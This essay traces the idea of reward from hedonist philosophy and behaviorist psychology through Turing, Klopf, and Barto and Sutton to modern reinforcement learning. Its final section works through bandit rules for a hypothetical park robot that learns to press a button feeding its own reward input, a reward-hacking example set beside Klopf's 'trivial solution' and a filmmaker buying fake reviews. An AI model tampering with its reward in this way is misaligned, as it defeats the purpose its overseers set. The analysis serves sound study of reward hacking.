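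In an encyclopedia article on hedonism, the philosopher Richard Brandt (1967) separated the claim that people's goal is pleasure from the claim that past enjoyment has shaped what they value. A child who enjoys being praised for generosity, for example, may grow up to value generosity. Past pleasure helps to explain the value, but the person's goal is now to be generous. People can even come to want fame after death, which they won't be around to enjoy. Brandt had little doubt that past enjoyment influences what people value, but he doubted that it was the whole explanation.

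The law of effect is a claim about how past satisfaction affects a response. It doesn't imply that the animal expects satisfaction, acts to get it, or wants nothing else. Any of these could still be true, because past pleasure might have taught an animal to pursue pleasure.

Some people plainly pursue pleasure. Duncker (1941), in *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, gives the example of a gourmet who works up an appetite to enjoy satisfying it. He also knew a boy who stuck one leg out of bed on cold nights because he liked feeling it get warm again. He contrasted them with an atheist who shoots a dictator to save the nation, certain of dying and expecting no reward after death. Duncker thought a good theory must fit both kinds of case, which seems right.

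One of Duncker's arguments for hedonism is that people often accept a substitute that has nothing in common with what they wanted except that it is pleasant. He had met a little girl who was crying because she couldn't go on a ride, and who was happy again once she had a piece of candy. Offering someone the pleasure without what they wanted is much like offering an agent the reward signal without the task. Duncker saw that the example was weak because the girl might simply have forgotten about the ride.

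Critics of Thorndike's law of effect asked how food could strengthen a cat's pull on a loop when the pull was over by the time the cat ate. Thorndike answered that some physical trace of the connection outlasts the response, and that the satisfaction acts on this trace. Postman also quotes a different answer, that a burned child avoids the fire because the flame has become frightening, not because the pain acted on the child's earlier movements. Postman thought nobody yet knew enough about neurons to decide between the two answers.

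### Effect without affect

John B. Watson, who made the word "behaviorism" famous in 1913, wanted psychology to be an objective science that predicts and controls behavior. The reasoning, as Staddon explains in *Behaviorism*, was that a science needs public data, and what a person learns through introspection isn't public. Only a rat can observe its own pleasure, so under Watson's rules no definition could include felt pleasure.

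Watson dismissed the law of effect. In a 1930 passage quoted in *Rethinking Reinforcement* (Baum, 2012), he wrote that most psychologists seemed to believe that "kind fairies" implant habits, and gave as his example Thorndike's talk of pleasure stamping in the successful movement. The criticism was somewhat unfair to Thorndike, who had defined satisfaction in terms of behavior almost twenty years earlier.

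Thorndike's explanation of learning moved further from pleasure as he got older. He came to attribute learning to what he called the "O.K. reaction", an unknown reaction of neurons that strengthened whatever connections it reached. It did not depend on sensory pleasure, had little to do with how intense the satisfier was, and could strengthen wrong or useless connections. By then, in many of his experiments, people learned arbitrary answers while an experimenter announced "Right" or "Wrong", sometimes with a small sum of money attached. Tolman and his colleagues objected that such announcements might simply tell people which answer was correct, whether or not people found them satisfying.

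These experiments also persuaded Thorndike to drop half of his original law. People seemed to repeat an answer about as often as expected by chance even after being told it was wrong, so he concluded that punishment doesn't directly weaken a response. At most, he thought, it makes the learner try something else, which reward can then strengthen. Critics replied that chance was the wrong comparison because people don't guess evenly among the possible answers. They measured how often people repeated an answer when told nothing about it, and found that hearing "Wrong" did weaken the response. Thorndike's group allowed for favorite answers and still found no such effect. If Thorndike was right, Bentham was wrong to treat pleasure and pain as matching influences on behavior.

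Postman summed up Thorndike's position with a borrowed pun, calling it a law of effect and not of affect. But he thought that removing affect could make the law circular. If we say that food strengthens lever pressing because it is satisfying, and that we know it is satisfying because the rat now presses more, we have explained nothing. Postman's parody of such a theory was that an animal does what it does because it does it, though he admitted that this was probably not entirely fair.

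Another psychologist, Ernest Hilgard, defended Thorndike in 1948. Thorndike's definition relies on whether an animal seeks or avoids a state, which an observer can find out without looking at learning. Hilgard was right about this, but Postman had a point about how Thorndike's group applied the definition, because they made no serious attempt to establish that people found the word "Right" satisfying before they credited satisfaction with the learning.

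Clark Hull tied reinforcement to the reduction of a bodily need such as hunger, and held that other events reinforce only because of their past association with such relief. Hull did not mention pleasure in his law, but O. H. Mowrer reintroduced it by saying that satisfaction, pleasure and the reduction of a drive were strictly equivalent. Postman called theorists who took Mowrer's view neo-hedonists, but noted that they no longer treated pleasure as the motive, as the old hedonists had. In the new theories, the discomfort of the drive was the motive, and the pleasure of relieving it led to learning.

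The personality psychologist Gordon Allport attacked this as the old mistake in a new form. He agreed that pleasure sometimes shows that an act has succeeded, but denied that it is the main reason the act becomes a habit. He mocked the idea that a personality grows as the "Great God Pleasure" keeps some acts and the "Great God Pain" banishes others.

Postman thought that both sides had a problem. Without pleasure or need reduction, the law is only the truism that what happens after a response somehow influences later responses. Including either one makes the law testable, as long as researchers measure satisfaction independently, but the evidence at the time covered a fairly narrow range of cases, mostly in animals.

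### Meehl's Martian

Paul Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) proposes a way to avoid the circularity without appealing to pleasure or need reduction. Meehl imagines a Martian who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, except perhaps curiosity, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after a while it almost always turns right.

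Turning right has several results. The rat twists its body to the right, gets closer to a green wall, and enters a box with knots in the wood. It also moves slightly nearer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across campus, and it finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and discovers that the color of the wall and the direction of the turn hardly matter, but that no preference develops without the seeds. The seeds also work better when the rat hasn't eaten for a while.

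If the Martian stopped there, "the rat learned because the seeds reinforced it" would add little to what it had already seen. So it tries the seeds on other behavior and finds that they also strengthen pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles. Meehl defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens at least one response the animal can learn. Under his Weak Law of Effect, any such stimulus also strengthens every other response the animal can learn. The law could be false, so it doesn't simply follow from the definition. Once the seeds have been shown to strengthen other responses, they can explain a new case of learning, just as a spring explains why a door keeps closing.

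Meehl allowed for exceptions to the law. He thought it would be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room, leave it in a box and come back to be fed. Baum describes real cases that Breland and Breland reported in 1961. The Brelands used food to train pigs and raccoons to handle coins, but the pigs began to root the coins along the ground and the raccoons began to clean them, as these animals do with food. Such failures limit the law, but they also support Meehl's main point that it isn't true by definition, since it couldn't fail if it were.

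He was less convincing about his Strong Law of Effect, which holds that all learning requires a reinforcer. He said this was also a factual claim, but admitted it would be hard to design an experiment that could refute it unless the law specified amounts and times. Even latent learning was compatible with it, because the rats' errors dropped sharply after they had found food.

Thorndike's definition required an observer to see the animal seek or keep a state, whereas Meehl's only requires the Martian to see a response become more frequent. Meehl had heard from a colleague, Wilse Webb, about preliminary experiments in which the click of an empty food dispenser strengthened a response in animals that had never had a chance to associate the click with food. He suggested that a rat in a dull box might be bored and like to make something happen. Whatever the reason, the click was a reinforcer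 by his definition, although few people would call it a reward.

### Skinner's choice of word

Skinner dealt with circularity in two sentences in 1938. He wrote that some stimuli are found to strengthen the behavior that precedes them and others aren't, and that we classify them accordingly. In 1950 he said that the law of effect "is no theory" and simply describes a procedure for changing how probable a response is.

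The word "reinforcement" suits Skinner's definition better than "reward" does. A reward is normally given for something, and we expect the recipient to like it. His definition requires neither. He fed his pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing, so the grain wasn't a reward for turning in circles, but he held that it reinforced the turning. In 1953 he wrote that only timing matters to the organism, and that a reinforcer must always reinforce something, because the animal is always doing something when it arrives.

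Baum objects that this is a theory after all, namely that closeness in time does the strengthening, and he thinks it is wrong. If a pizza arrives while he is watching television, he doesn't become more inclined to watch television. He proposes instead that food changes how an animal divides its time, by bringing out activities that are linked to food in its species or that have produced food before. If he is right, the word "reinforcement" is misleading too, because nothing gets stronger. A rat would still press a lever more when pressing produces food.

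Most behaviorists, with Mowrer as the main exception, removed pleasure from their definitions, but they had much less success removing it from their ordinary language. Thorndike defines satisfaction by behavior, but on the same page he writes that we usually teach an animal something by "rewarding him when he does" it. Skinner acknowledged in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that philosophies of hedonism had foreshadowed the process by which consequences change what an individual does.

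Meehl suspected that even the most sophisticated reinforcement theorists retained a little hedonism in their thinking. He saw no reason for anyone to pretend that they could talk about rewards without faintly imagining pleasure. He considered this harmless because no definition or law in the science depended on it. That is a fair defense for psychologists who count lever presses, since what they imagine doesn't change the counts, but it is weaker for people who adopt the word "reward" without the definition.

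## From Turing and Klopf to the reinforcement learning textbook

### Turing's pleasure-pain system

In 1948 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote a report on machines that could learn. One of his designs had two special inputs, one for "pleasure" and one for "pain", but he had no computer to run it on.

In a history of reinforcement learning for *AI Magazine*, Barto (2019) quotes the key passage from Turing. Turing's machine works from a description that lists what to do in each configuration, and at first this description has gaps. When the machine reaches a gap, it picks an action at random, enters it in the description tentatively, and carries it out. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus makes them all permanent.

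Suppose the machine reaches three gaps in a row and happens to pick left, right and left. If the teacher now gives it pleasure, all three choices become permanent, even if only the last one did any good. Turing's machine could therefore pick up useless habits. In a paper published the same year, Skinner argued that his pigeons had picked up superstitions in much the same way. Pain also removes good tentative choices along with bad ones.

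Once an entry is permanent, the machine acts on it every time, whether or not pleasure follows. The description records only actions, not their results, so the machine can't choose an action for the pleasure it will bring. Troland would have called this a hedonism of the past.

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote of rewards and punishments instead, and defined them by their effects. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes the events shortly before it less likely to. Meehl's Martian, which appeared the same year, could have used these definitions. Turing added that they "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

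Turing did not expect teaching to rely mostly on rewards. He had taught one such machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. A teacher who can only reward or punish passes on very little information. Turing imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and thought the child would end up very sore. He preferred to use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and then to teach it mostly by giving orders.

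### The first learning machines and the turn to error correction

Turing's 1948 report was little known for decades, so other people probably didn't get the idea from it. They took it from psychology, often by imitating a rat in a maze. In 1935, *Popular Science* described a mechanical rat that could find its way through a maze. In 1951, Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built SNARC, a network of 40 artificial neurons that simulated a maze-running rat, according to *1951 – SNARC Maze Solver*, a page on the website Cyberneticzoo. SNARC's connections changed in strength depending on how well it did.

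In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a network that learned by reward, and Minsky described another in his doctoral thesis. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, written after he and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award, Barto says that Farley and Clark's program was, as far as he knows, the first machine learning of any kind on a digital computer.

Most researchers then switched to supervised learning, some apparently without realizing it. A supervised system that answers 4 when the right answer is 7 has an error of −3, so it can work out that its answer should have been 3 higher. A reward doesn't contain this information. As Barto points out, a film critic can pan a film without knowing what the director should have done instead.

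Learning from rewards is easy to confuse with learning from correct answers when there are only two possible answers. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s, can learn to sort inputs into two classes from being told only "right" or "wrong". Although this looks like reward and punishment, the feedback reveals the correct answer, because if one answer is wrong, the other must be right. Barto and Sutton (1981) spend some time on this point in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* because they thought other researchers had misunderstood it.

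The phrase "trial and error" added to the confusion between learning from rewards and learning from correct answers. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff compared training their network to a boss's search for a better worker by trial and error, although the network learned by correcting its answers against a given set of right ones. Farley and Clark had also moved away from learning by reward. At the end of their 1954 paper they hoped that their method would lead to systems that classify patterns, and their next paper was entirely about classification, which doesn't require rewards if the researcher already knows the right class for each pattern.

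A few people kept working on learning by reward. Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. In his 1961 survey of artificial intelligence, Minsky gave the subject a prominent place and named the credit assignment problem, the problem of deciding which of the many moves in a won game deserve credit. Turing's machine handled this problem crudely, by crediting every tentative entry equally.

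By the 1970s most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols and had lost interest in neurons. Nils Nilsson, a leading researcher, wrote in 1974 that it didn't matter for understanding intelligence whether the basic components were neurons, relays or vacuum tubes, but Harry Klopf thought it mattered a great deal.

### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, began by comparing brains to societies, with neurons in the place of people. Both are networks of many similar elements, both adapt to experience, and both can often recover after losing many of their elements. Klopf then quoted Aristotle's remark that happiness is the end at which all actions aim, took this to mean that people are hedonists, and concluded that neurons are hedonists too.

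Klopf admitted that this reasoning was less than rigorous, and said he would not have taken it so far without support from experiments. The step from Aristotle to hedonism is the weakest. Aristotle used "happiness" to mean a life that goes well as a whole, and he did not think this was the same as pleasure. Butler's and Hume's objections to hedonism as a theory of human motivation also apply here, and Klopf doesn't answer them.

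Klopf did say exactly what pleasure and pain are for a neuron. A resting neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons can move this voltage toward the level at which the neuron fires (depolarization) or away from it (hyperpolarization). Klopf identified depolarization with pleasure and hyperpolarization with pain, because he thought it obvious that pleasure is excitatory and pain inhibitory. This is not obvious, and Postman had already objected to Spencer and Bain that intense pain may well go with more nervous activity.

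The quantity that a neuron is supposed to maximize over a period is

μ = D − H

D is the total depolarization, the exciting direction, during the period, and H is the total hyperpolarization, both measured from the resting voltage. If the voltage spends 10 milliseconds at 5 millivolts above rest and then 4 milliseconds at 5 millivolts below, D is 50, H is 20 and μ is 30.

Klopf used the term heterostasis for the condition in which such a quantity is at its maximum. He contrasted it with homeostasis, in which the body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating off when the room is warm enough, whereas a device that maximized temperature would leave it on. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby had argued that homeostasis is the goal of much or all of normal adult behavior, but Klopf thought it was only a subgoal. In his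 view, animals eat and keep warm so that they can go on getting pleasure, and survival may be less central to their behavior than people had assumed.

The neuron in Klopf's model adds up its incoming signals, each multiplied by the strength, or weight, of the synapse it arrives through. Excitatory synapses have positive weights and inhibitory synapses have negative ones. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. Three rules then govern learning:

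- When the neuron fires, every synapse that was active in the run-up to firing becomes eligible for change.
- If depolarization follows within a limited time, the eligible excitatory synapses get stronger.
- If hyperpolarization follows instead, the eligible inhibitory synapses get stronger.

Klopf took the timing from experiments on conditioning in animals. A change in voltage has the most effect about 400 milliseconds after the neuron fires and none after a few seconds, and larger voltage changes alter the weights more. He also added a restriction, which he called zerosetting, that reinforcement can't strengthen the synapse that delivers it. Without this restriction, any signal that kept repeating would reinforce itself.

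### One neuron at work

In an example with made-up numbers that follows Klopf's rules, a neuron has a threshold of 1. It has two excitatory synapses, A and B, with weights of 0.6 each, and an inhibitory synapse, C, with a weight of −0.1. When all three receive a signal of strength 1, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the neuron fires.

Suppose the firing helps move a paw, the paw presses a lever, and the arrival of food excites the neuron through a fourth synapse, F, about 400 milliseconds later. A and B were active before the neuron fired, so they get stronger, say to 0.7 each. C was active too, but it doesn't change because inhibitory synapses only change after hyperpolarization. F was silent when the neuron fired, so it also stays the same.

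The same signals now add up to 1.3, well above the threshold. The neuron will fire even if the signal at A drops to 0.6, since the total is then 1.02. Before the food came, the weaker signal would have given a total of only 0.86, too low for the neuron to fire. Klopf used this to explain why an animal trained with one stimulus also responds to similar ones.

If hyperpolarization had followed the firing, A and B would have stayed at 0.6 while C fell to, say, −0.3. The total would be 0.9, and the neuron would no longer fire. C would then stop changing, because a synapse becomes eligible only when the neuron fires. The neuron would therefore be only just inhibited, which Klopf thought explained why an animal that has stopped making a response needs so little retraining to start again.

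Klopf wrote that the neuron "waits" after firing to "see how it will be affected", but nothing in the example requires it to wait or see. The weights change according to what came after the neuron fired, and the new weights determine whether it fires next time. The neuron never compares the excitation it would get from firing with what it would get from staying silent. Klopf defined "to seek a goal" as to converge on some state by means of feedback, and by this definition a thermostat seeks 20 degrees. So his claim that neurons seek pleasure is much weaker than it sounds, at least until he discusses what neurons feel.

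The neuron could raise μ more easily by setting all its inhibitory weights to zero and all its excitatory weights to their upper limits. Every signal it received would then excite it as much as possible, whatever it did. Klopf called this method "trivial". He said that only the other method, firing at times that bring in more excitation, could be a basis for learning and survival, and he chose rules meant to exclude the trivial one.

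The trivial solution closely resembles wireheading, since the neuron would get its pleasure by changing how it registers signals instead of by doing anything useful. Klopf avoided this by giving the neuron a particular learning rule rather than a free choice of how to maximize μ. He didn't argue that a maximizer would avoid the trivial solution.

The experimental support Klopf relied on was mixed. In 1964 Bindman, Lippold and Redfearn passed a weak current into the cortex of rats. It was too weak to make neurons fire, but it depolarized them slightly, so whenever one did fire, some depolarization followed. After five to ten minutes, the neurons fired more often for up to five hours. Current in the opposite direction made them fire less often. Klopf's model predicts both results.

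In another series of studies, Bureš and Burešová recorded from nearly 250 neurons in rats. Of the neurons that changed, about half changed in the direction Klopf's theory predicts and half in the opposite direction, so the theory did not really pass the test. Klopf suggested that the artificial current might have caused the reversals and set them aside, but he conceded that the theory would need a second type of neuron if they were real.

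### From pleasure-seeking neurons to a pleasure-seeking animal

Klopf argued that if all the elements of a system seek the same thing, the whole system will plausibly seek it too. He applied this idea to animals, families, cities and nations, all of which he called heterostats.

Klopf proposed that in animals, the limbic system and the hypothalamus can detect by innate mechanisms whether the animal's actions are restoring its bodily balance. If they are, as when a hungry animal eats, these regions send excitation to many other parts of the brain. The excitation depolarizes neurons that fired shortly beforehand, including those that produced the action, and so makes them more likely to fire in the same situation. In Klopf's theory, depolarization is a neuron's pleasure, so neurons get pleasure mostly when the animal gets what it needs. Thorndike's hypothesis about neurons had also depended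 on what is good for neurons coinciding with what is good for the animal.

Klopf also meant the word "pleasure" literally. He held that elementary pleasure is a neuron undergoing depolarization, and that more complex feelings are patterns of many such neurons. He thought the feelings we are aware of come from the reticular formation, and that their intensity depends on how many of its neurons are depolarized compared with how many are hyperpolarized. Other parts of the brain also have pleasures and pains, in his view, but we are no more aware of them than of what goes on in someone else's cortex. Thorndike had called neurons a ruling class but had not made such strong claims about them.

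Klopf's argument from neurons to the whole animal is weak. If every fishing crew maximizes its own catch, the fleet may end up with no fish. Neurons that each maximize their own excitation might together make the animal maximize its pleasure, but Klopf would need to show that they do.

Even if the neurons cooperated, the result might not be an animal that pursues pleasure. Barto describes Klopf's hypothesis as basically the law of effect inside a single neuron, and that law doesn't require the learner to want anything. A rat built from Klopf's neurons could keep pressing a lever for pellets that now disgusted it, as Adams's overtrained rats did. To explain why Adams and Dickinson's other rats stopped pressing, Klopf would need something in the brain that represents the pellet and its current value.

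### What survived at Amherst

In 1977 the US Air Force began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether Klopf's theory had scientific merit. Klopf, by then a senior scientist at an Air Force base in Ohio, had helped get the money and was the Air Force's project engineer. The university hired Andrew Barto as a postdoctoral researcher. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology at Stanford and had been corresponding with Klopf about conditioning, joined soon afterward as a graduate student. They had to deliver only reports, and Barto remembers having almost complete freedom.

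They simulated "adaptive elements" on a computer to see whether rules like Klopf's could solve problems, and they looked into whether anyone had already tried such rules. They didn't test whether real neurons behave as Klopf said. Their final report, in 1981, was more than 500 pages long.

The early elements were unstable. If an element fires and, by chance, slightly more excitation than inhibition arrives afterward, the rule makes its weights a little more positive. The same incoming signals then produce more excitation, which counts as further reward and raises the weights again. Eventually the weights reach their limits and the element is useless, because it responds the same way to everything.

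This closely resembles the trivial solution that Klopf had tried to exclude. But a short run of bad luck could start the same process in the opposite direction and leave an element with its weights as negative as possible. An element that maximized its excitation would hardly end up this way. The fault was that the weights determined how much reward each signal delivered, and the reward then changed the weights.

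Barto and Sutton's main remedy was to treat a change in excitation, instead of its level, as the reward. Steady excitation then produces no learning, and the end of a punishment works as a reward, as it does in animals. They found that this also let them drop zerosetting. Most neurons probably fire more often than every 400 milliseconds, so with zerosetting their synapses would rarely be eligible to change. Later they began to use elements with a separate input for reward, which did not affect whether the element fired. They had gradually realized that the most interesting parts of Klopf's idea did not require excitation in general to act as reward.

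They kept Klopf's emphasis on maximization and agreed with him that it is logically more fundamental than seeking equilibrium. A device that can maximize a score can also keep a room at 20 degrees, if the score rises as the temperature gets closer to 20. But a device that can only correct errors needs a target, so it can't maximize a score when nobody knows how high the score can go. They said it was harder to answer whether maximizing is also more fundamental in nature.

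Barto and Sutton also kept the idea of learning from evaluation, which they called learning with a critic. A teacher has to know the right answer, so a system that needs one can only solve problems that someone has largely solved already. A critic only has to judge whether the latest attempt was better than the last. Some critics rarely give feedback, as in chess, where the result comes after dozens of moves. Barto and Sutton compared a learner in this situation to a climber on a flat plain with a few isolated peaks, who needs foothills to find the way up. The learner can make its own foothills by noticing which neutral events tend to come before a reward and treating them as progress. Reinforcement learning now uses value estimates for this purpose.

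By 1981 the project had gone beyond the law of effect. One of their networks learned a model of its surroundings and used it to try out actions before taking them. This gave it a simple form of latent learning, which Tolman and Honzik had reported in rats.

Klopf's claim that depolarization is felt pleasure plays no part in these models, but the talk of goals remained. In explaining Klopf, Barto and Sutton write that an animal's direct goal may be to maximize certain types of sensations, with survival and reproduction as side effects. They also suggest thinking of the critic as part of the learner, whose goal is then to get its environment to provide the inputs it ranks highest. On this description, the learner's goal concerns what reaches its senses, so a fake input would do as well as a real one. The description is convenient for setting up the mathematics, but the simulations didn't test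 whether a trained system has that goal.

### "A learning system that wants something"

In the preface to the first edition of their textbook, published in 1998, Sutton and Barto write that by late 1979 they had realized that perhaps the simplest of the ideas they were studying in this project had received surprisingly little attention. The idea was "a learning system that wants something" and adapts its behavior to maximize a special signal from its environment. They describe such a system as "hedonistic" and add that the idea is now called reinforcement learning.

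The founders of the field say that "reinforcement learning" is a new name for what they used to call hedonistic learning, which is very direct evidence of influence. The new name is an odd choice, since Skinner, a behaviorist, had preferred the word "reinforcement" because it didn't imply wanting or enjoyment.

The preface also conflates two descriptions that Klopf's neuron shows to be separable. The neuron fits the second half of the sentence because it changes its behavior in a way that tends to increase a certain signal. That doesn't settle whether it wants the signal, but the preface treats the answer as obvious. Still, for a preface, "wants something" is a good short way to explain how the authors differed from people who worked on pattern classification.

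Both editions of the textbook are dedicated to Klopf's memory. The 2018 edition has a section called "Hedonistic Neurons" and credits him with the insight that systems that try to maximize something, "whatever that might be", are different in kind from systems that seek equilibrium. But Klopf did specify what such systems maximize, and that part of his theory failed in the simulations. In the article he wrote after the Turing Award, Barto says that not all of the theory withstood examination.

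### Maximization without pleasure

Reinforcement learning grew out of control engineering as well as the study of animals. Control engineers design the devices that steer rockets and run chemical plants. In the early 1990s Sutton, Barto and Ronald Williams explained reinforcement learning to these engineers in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, which divided control problems into two classes. In one, the controller has to keep a system on a set course. In the other, called optimal control, it has to make some measure of the system's behavior as large or as small as possible, and nobody needs to know the best course in advance. This is much the same as Klopf's distinction between homeostasis and heterostasis, except that it doesn't involve pleasure.

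Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a standard method for optimal control, in the 1950s. It works backward from the end. Suppose a van at junction A can reach its depot through B or through C. A to B takes 6 minutes and B to the depot takes 4, while A to C takes 2 and C to the depot takes 9. We first mark B with a 4 and C with a 9, the minutes from each to the depot. Going through B takes 10 minutes and going through C takes 11, so the van should go through B, and we mark A with a 10. Anyone planning a longer route through A can use that 10 without looking at the roads beyond A.

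The marks are effectively value estimates, with minutes to minimize instead of reward to maximize. The method needs a map, but a reinforcement learning system usually has to find out where the roads go. According to Sutton and Barto, nobody fully combined dynamic programming with learning from experience until Chris Watkins did so in 1989. Watkins used a framework called a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next situation and reward depend only on the current situation and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook now defines the whole problem of reinforcement learning as the optimal control of a Markov decision process that the learner doesn't fully know. Barto recalls that they wanted to "speak the language" of the older subjects so that experts in them would take an interest.

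A pole-balancing machine had already combined the two lines of work. In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers built BOXES, a program that pushed a cart left or right along a short track to keep a pole on top of it upright. The program received the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast the angle was changing. It sorted these four measurements coarsely into 3, 3, 6 and 3 grades, which gives 162 combinations, or boxes. For each box it recorded how long the pole had usually stayed up after a push in each direction, and it chose the direction with the better record. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and their colleague Charles Anderson took up the same task with a program that used learned predictions to guide it and whose only reward signal was a penalty for failure.

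BOXES learns from evaluation and gets better at maximizing a number, like the systems that people describe as wanting reward, but no one would say that it dreads the fall of the pole. Once BOXES had trained enough, an engineer could copy the preferred push for each of the 162 boxes into a list, disconnect the failure signal, and use the list to balance the pole. The resulting controller would not contain the measure that the engineer used to judge it.

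The influence of control theory weakens the case that psychology alone produced the idea of a reward-maximizing agent. Engineers got the mathematics of maximizing from control theory, and they would have described reinforcement learning systems as maximizers even without Thorndike's experiments on cats. Klopf and the psychologists contributed the idea that the maximizer wants or enjoys what it maximizes.

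### From "reward hypothesis" to "Reward is enough"

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of one number, assumes that a suitable number always exists. This is a stronger claim than he and Barto made in 1981, when they noted that a learner may have several measures of success and no good way to combine them, so that one outcome is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Someone choosing between a safer job and a more interesting one may be in this position. Sutton and Barto thought that such cases called for game theory and would become important when many goal-seeking elements interact, as neurons might.

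In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton used the hypothesis to explain intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel that only has to keep its hunger down. To do this well, it has to recognize nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and perhaps mislead other squirrels that are watching. Maximizing one simple reward in a complicated world would therefore require perception, planning, memory and social skill.

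Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton deny that this is behaviorism. They have a point, because unlike strict behaviorists, they put no limits on what goes on inside the agent. But Glukhov, who found a large overlap with radical behaviorism, is also partly right, since both views explain very different abilities by a history of reward and leave the inner workings to be filled in later. The squirrel example in "Reward Is Enough" shows only that an animal that was very good at keeping hunger down would need these skills. It doesn't show that the squirrel buries nuts in order to reduce its hunger signal, since a squirrel that simply likes burying nuts would do equally well.

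In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards measured in the world instead of supplied by human judges. The possible rewards they list include profit, exam results and energy consumption, as well as hunger, pleasure and pain. That same year, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the reward is arbitrary. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it is getting nuts. For animals in general, he said, it is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain, a view close to Bentham's.

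The article Barto wrote after winning the Turing Award is more historical, and it gives pleasure a larger role than some of the original documents do. He writes that Turing proposed the pleasure-pain system as the foundation of machine intelligence, but Turing wrote in 1950 that rewards and punishments could "at best be a part of the teaching process".

To explain how reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning, Barto describes a filmmaker who wants to raise the scores a website gives their films. The filmmaker can't learn from a score what would have made the film better, so they have to try different films and see how they do. This clearly and accurately describes the information available to a learner. But Barto's filmmaker wants the score, and so would have good reason to pay for fake reviews. Another filmmaker might make more of whatever had scored well before, out of habit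 or because they had come to like making those films. The scores would have shaped both careers in the same way, but only the first filmmaker would be interested in fake reviews.

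## What the learning rules imply about seeking reward

The rule that updates a learner partly determines whether it ends up like the filmmaker who would buy fake reviews, and the common rules are simple enough to work through by hand. Imagine a robot in a park that repeatedly chooses among three actions. Binning a piece of litter earns a reward of 1, idling earns 0, and pressing a button on its side sends a 10 straight to its reward input. The designers want a clean park, so a robot that presses the button instead of binning litter is wireheading.

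### Strengthening the chosen action

One of the simplest rules makes no prediction for each action. Sutton and Barto call it the gradient bandit algorithm, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The robot stores a number H, called a preference, for each action, and it picks each action with a probability proportional to e^H, where e is about 2.718. After each action, the preferences change as follows:

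H(chosen action) rises by α × (R − B) × (1 − its probability)

H(each other action) falls by α × (R − B) × its probability

R is the reward, and α is a step size that sets how fast the robot learns. B is a baseline, normally the average of past rewards, and a reward below B reverses both changes. Only differences between preferences matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them has no effect. Sutton and Barto point out that a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward".

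Suppose the robot starts with a 49 percent chance of binning litter, a 49 percent chance of idling and a 2 percent chance of pressing the button. The step size is 0.1 and there is no baseline, so B is 0. If the robot bins some litter, its preference for binning rises by 0.051, and its preferences for idling and pressing fall by 0.049 and 0.002. The new probabilities are about 51.5, 46.6 and 2.0 percent, so the chance of pressing the button barely changes.

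If the robot presses the button instead, its preference for pressing rises by 0.98 and the other two preferences fall by 0.49 each. The chance of another press rises from 2 percent to about 8 percent, and would reach 26 percent after a second press and 52 percent after a third. The robot is learning to wirehead, but only because it happened to press the button. The first press would not have come any sooner if the button had sent a reward of a million instead of 10.

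On average, though, the rule favors the button from the start. Sutton and Barto prove that the average change, taken over everything the robot might do next, is in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. At the starting probabilities, this average is +0.019 for the button's preference, +0.015 for binning and −0.034 for idling. The button's gain comes entirely from the 2 percent of cases when the robot presses it. If the chance of a press stayed at 2 percent, more than a third of such robots would not press the button in their first 50 steps, and all their rewards would have come from binning. So a particular robot may not be learning to press the button, even though the rule moves toward maximum reward on average.

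Suppose a robot has come to press nearly every time, and an engineer then disconnects the button. With no baseline, a reward of 0 makes every change in the formula 0, so the useless presses don't weaken pressing. The robot carries on until it happens to bin some litter. By contrast, Skinner's pigeon that hopped 10,000 times after its food stopped was slowly giving up. With a baseline, a reward of 0 counts as below average, and the robot's pressing does weaken.

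This makes it hard to say what the robot is seeking. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward-seeking agent by its reliable choices, without requiring any inner representation of reward. The robot seems to meet that definition while the button works. But it would also press the button if it didn't work, so it would be odd to say that it presses to get the reward.

### Learning to predict reward

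Another kind of learner keeps a value estimate Q for each action and corrects it whenever it takes that action:

new Q = old Q + α × (R − old Q)

The part in parentheses is the prediction error. Suppose all three estimates start at 0, the robot breaks ties by choosing binning, and the step size is again 0.1. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate 95 percent of the time. Otherwise it explores by picking one of the three actions at random.

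At first the robot nearly always bins litter, and its estimate for binning rises toward 1. It presses the button only when it explores and happens to pick the button, which has a 1 in 60 chance on each step, so the first press takes 60 steps on average. That press raises the button's estimate from 0 to 1.0, just above the estimate for binning, which never quite reaches 1. From then on the robot prefers the button and bins litter only when exploring, about once in 60 steps. The second press raises the button's estimate to 1.9, and further presses take it toward 10.

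One press has a much bigger effect here than it had on the preferences, because this robot acts on the highest estimate, however narrow the lead. Whether one press puts the button ahead depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.05, the first press would raise the button's estimate to only 0.5, and the robot would usually go back to binning until it tried the button again while exploring.

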